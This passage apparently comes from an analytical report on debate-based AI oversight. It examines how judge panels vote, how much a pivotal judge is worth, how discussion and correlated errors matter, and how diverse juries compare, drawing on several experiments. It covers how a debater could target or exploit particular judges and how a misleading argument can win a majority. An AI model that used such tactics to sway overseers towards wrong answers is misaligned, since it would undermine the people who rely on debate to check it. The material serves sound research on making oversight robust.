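Giving more weight to judges who are surer of their answers also reduces the middle judge's importance. Suppose the supporter votes for the debater with a confidence of 80 out of 100, the opponent votes against with 70, and the undecided judge votes against with 5. The debater wins 80 to 75, although two of the three judges voted against it.

If the undecided judge's confidence were 20, the debater would lose 80 to 90. It could still win without changing anyone's vote, either by making its supporter more confident (winning 95 to 90) or by making the opposing judge less confident (winning 80 to 75). Neither would help under majority rule. Confidence weighting therefore rewards a debater for reassuring judges who already agree with it, which is usually easy.

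Carro and colleagues tried both majority and confidence-weighted voting in a study with 507 human participants and several AI judges. They simulated human panels by sorting people who had read the same debate in separate sessions into 72 groups of three and working out how each group would have voted. The debaters knew nothing about the judges' beliefs, so the results show how the voting rules perform when debaters don't target particular judges.

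| Rule | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Both gains are statistically significant, but they measure the effect of reading the debate, not of voting. In a largely overlapping pool, individual judges were right 61.3% of the time after the debate, so majority voting seems to have added about one point. A majority of three independent judges with that accuracy would have been right about 67% of the time, though 72 groups are too few to show that the difference is real. The advantage of confidence weighting over majority voting is even less certain, since it was right for only two more of the 72 groups.

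People's confidence was some guide to their accuracy. When the researchers kept only judgments with a confidence of at least 85, the share of right answers rose from 61.3% to 75.0%, but only 27.6% of the judgments remained. But a persuader can raise confidence without improving accuracy. People who heard a lone consultant became 16 points more confident on average and slightly less accurate, while those who read a debate became 10 points more confident and considerably more accurate.

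The AI judges each started from an assigned view, either correct or mistaken, and their confidence was a poor indicator of whether their answers were right. They were about 10 points more confident in an answer when it fit their assigned view, but only 3.5 points more confident when it was correct. Weighting votes by confidence on an AI panel could therefore favor answers that match the judges' starting views more than it favors correct ones.

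### What one deciding judge was worth

The same study contains the closest thing to a direct measurement of a pivotal judge's value. For each debate, Carro and colleagues set up pairs of panels of Claude Sonnet 4 judges that differed only in whether one judge was assigned the correct or the mistaken view to start from. That judge's view determined which side began with the majority: two to one in panels of three, and four to three in panels of seven.

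| Panel and rule | Right when the majority starts from the correct view | Right when the majority starts from the mistaken view | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three judges, majority vote | 95.5% | 12.1% | 83.3 points |
| Three judges, weighted vote | 95.5% | 15.2% | 80.3 points |
| Seven judges, majority vote | 91.9% | 20.7% | 71.2 points |
| Seven judges, weighted vote | 81.3% | 42.9% | 38.4 points |

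Changing what one judge believed changed the verdict in most cases, as the pivotal-judge calculation predicts. On the same model's discussion panels, 97.1% of judges who started with the correct view were right after the debate, compared with 3.9% of the others. With those figures, the formula *V* = *A* + *d* × *p* gives the deciding judge on a panel of three a pivot probability of 0.93 and predicts a difference of 87 points; the measured difference was 83.

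That is the effect of replacing one set of instructions with another, which changed a judge's vote by about 93 points. A debater can influence a judge only through its arguments. A push of 0.35 on an undecided judge changes her vote by 8.7 points, which would shift the verdict by about eight points if the pivot probability were 0.93. The debates in the experiment seldom changed the majority's answer, which was the same before and after reading the debate in 84% of the three-judge panels.

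The panels were also close to the best case for a debater who wants a pivotal judge, since the other judges were firmly and evenly divided. If all seven judges were equally likely to vote either way, each would have only a 31% chance of being pivotal.

Confidence weighting hardly changed the deciding judge's value on panels of three but nearly halved it on panels of seven. The researchers think confident minorities outweighed the majority more often on the larger panels. This helped when the majority was wrong and hurt when it was right. Across both panel sizes, weighted voting was right 62.1% of the time and majority voting 56.3%.

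The human groups' verdicts depended less on what most members believed at the start. After the debate, groups in which most people had begun with the correct view of the topic were right 83.3% of the time, and the other groups were right 41.7% of the time. These groups weren't matched pairs and could differ by more than one judge, so the 42-point difference doesn't measure the value of a single person's vote. But it suggests that debaters have a better chance of changing a human panel's verdict than the AI results imply.

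### When judges talk before voting

A judge who hears that the others disagree with her may change her vote to match theirs, so a debater who has won two judges may get the third vote without having to persuade her. In some of Carro and colleagues' experiments, AI judges discussed the debate for three rounds before giving a final answer. On panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, 25.1% of judges who were in the minority after the debate changed their answers during the discussion, compared with 8.2% of those in the majority. When the researchers required the panel to agree, 53.8% of minority judges changed their answers.

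Under majority rule, this conformity is of little use to the debater. Winning the pivotal judge's vote already secures the verdict, and a discussion gives the judge on the other side a chance to change the pivotal judge's mind. If judges change their answers independently at the rates for panels that didn't have to agree, a 2–1 majority holds after discussion 88% of the time. Winning the pivotal judge's first vote would then add 76 percentage points to the debater's chance of winning, instead of the 100 it adds without discussion.

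Under unanimity, the best judge to target depends heavily on how likely a lone dissenter is to conform. Suppose that when the 0.9/0.5/0.1 panel splits 2–1 in the debater's favour, the remaining judge gives way with probability *c*, and the debater loses otherwise. The gain per unit of push is then 0.0225 + 0.1825*c* for the middle judge and 0.0405 + 0.0045*c* for the most opposed judge. The most opposed judge is the better target if the remaining judge never gives way, but the middle judge becomes the better target once *c* passes about 10%. At 54%, pushing the middle judge gains nearly three times as much as pushing the most opposed one. If the remaining judge always gives way, the panel in effect decides by majority, and the gain from pushing the middle judge is 0.205, about nine times the 0.0225 gained when the remaining judge never gives way.

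The AI panels that had to agree behaved in much this way. They reached the right verdict 81.9% of the time when the majority started with the correct view and 8.1% when it started with the mistaken one. Changing one judge's assigned view therefore changed the rate of correct verdicts by 74 percentage points. If the same judges had needed unanimity but voted without talking, all three would rarely have given the right answer on either kind of panel, and changing one judge's view would have changed the rate by about 3.5 points.

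How often minority judges gave way is less certain than the verdicts. Only 4.1% of panels failed to agree, which is hard to reconcile with nearly half of the minority judges holding out.

A debater would also want to know whether judges who were right changed their answers as readily as those who were wrong. The table shows how often a judge in the minority changed her answer on panels that didn't have to be unanimous.

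| Panel | Minority judges who started from the correct view and gave up the right answer | Minority judges who started from the mistaken view and gave up the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges drawn from several models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges drawn from several models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

When all the judges on a panel were the same model, they gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones, while judges on panels of different models gave up wrong answers more readily. This difference is statistically clear only for panels of seven. If it holds generally, discussion among identical judges would help a debater who had won a majority for the wrong answer, and discussion among different models would help a debater defending the right answer.

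People changed their minds less during discussion. Groups of two to four judges chatted online for three to ten minutes with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Only about one person in ten switched answers, roughly as many to the wrong answer as to the right one, and accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%. Confidence still rose by five points. A longer argument between people who know each other might produce more conformity, especially if they had to agree before they could leave.

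### Judges who make the same mistakes

Targeting one judge makes sense only if an argument can move her without moving the others, which may be impossible with AI judges. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested juries of language models that chose the better of two responses. For some juries, they asked one model for its verdict several times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary, and took a majority vote.

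They then measured how strongly the jurors' errors were correlated, on a scale where 0 means the jurors err independently and 1 means they all err on the same items. On a deliberately tricky set of 419 comparisons, the correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97 for juries of Qwen3 models and between 0.66 and 0.71 for juries of MiniMax models. Extra jurors therefore added very little accuracy. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time alone, 47.5% as a jury of three and 48.2% as a jury of five.

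When the correlation is this high, a single judge rarely decides the outcome. If each of three judges is right half the time, the chance that a given judge has the deciding vote because the other two disagree is 0.5 × (1 − correlation). That chance is 50% when errors are independent, but it would be 15 to 17% for the MiniMax juries and no more than 3% for the Qwen3 juries.

For a debater facing such a panel, the targeted argument and the best general argument become the same thing.

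The shared weakness may be unrelated to the arguments. Carro and colleagues found that the small model Gemma-3-4B strongly favoured whichever side it read first. Gemma judges that had started from the correct view were right 94.8% of the time if the correct side came first and 29.3% if it came second. Adding more Gemma judges wouldn't remove this bias. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no clear preference for the side it read first or second, so a panel with both models would have at least one judge whose vote didn't depend on the order.

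But mixing models doesn't guarantee independent errors. Yang and colleagues also tested juries of different models, and these too were less accurate than they would have been if their jurors had erred independently. All the jurors had the same prompt, which may have caused them to make some of the same mistakes.

### Diverse juries

In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) propose diverse juries as a partial defence against debaters who exploit a judge's systematic errors. According to Carro and colleagues, the three argue on theoretical grounds that such errors can let a dishonest debater win, and that jurors with different blind spots would make this harder. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris warns that a jury whose members share a bias can amplify it.

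A simple calculation shows how amplification works. Suppose that a misleading argument wins over any judge with a probability of 60%, and that the judges otherwise vote independently. It then wins a majority of three judges 64.8% of the time and a majority of seven 71.0% of the time. The majority vote averages out whatever varies between the judges and keeps the bias they share. (If the judges also made every mistake together, as the Qwen3 juries nearly did, the figure would stay close to 60% on a panel of any size.)

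The evidence for diverse juries is encouraging but limited. On Carro and colleagues' panels of seven different AI judges, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. On panels of seven copies of one model, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. But the diverse judges differed in both model and assigned personality, so it's unclear which of the two helped. The researchers also didn't test diverse panels that voted without discussion, the case that matters most for a majority verdict. Their debaters argued for fixed statements, whereas a debater trained to win might look for the claims that a particular jury would find hardest to judge.

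Human judges may read debates in more varied ways than AI judges do. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, judges who decided by looking for inconsistencies sided with the biased debater in two of eight cases, while the others did so 63% of the time. Eight cases are weak evidence, but a panel with one such judge would be harder to win with a single trick.

A drawback of a diverse panel is that the debater can choose which judges to target. Carro and colleagues showed the same debates to five AI models after instructing each to start from the mistaken view. The last column of the table gives the change in each model's accuracy in log-odds, so a positive figure means that the debate moved the judge towards the right answer.

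| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% | +1.9 |
| GPT-4o | 17.7% | 26.8% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1% | 7.6% | +0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% | −0.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% | −1.2 |

Voters in the campaign experiments mostly responded alike, but these judges' responses varied. A debater defending the right answer before a mixed panel would have good reason to tailor its arguments to Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though that judge was the most firmly opposed of the five at the start. Some of the variation may come from how strictly each model followed the instruction to keep its assigned view unless the debate gave it strong reasons to change.

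Even so, a debater who can sway only one judge on a diverse panel gains less than one who can sway every judge on a uniform panel. In the earlier calculation for three undecided judges, a trick that worked on only one shifted the verdict about a third as much as one that worked on all three. To match the larger effect, the debater would need to fit a different trick for each judge into only a few hundred words.

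Organisers who try to make a panel fair can accidentally create a pivotal judge. In one experiment, Carro and colleagues put a human judge in a room with two AI judges instructed to start from opposite views. After the debate, the two AI judges still disagreed in about two-thirds of the rooms, and in all of those the human would have decided the verdict if the three had voted. A panel with one member from each camp and a neutral third is balanced, but it is also the 0.9/0.5/0.1 panel, on which a debater gains a lot by targeting the middle judge. Three undecided judges would be just as balanced, and a debater would gain much less from targeting.
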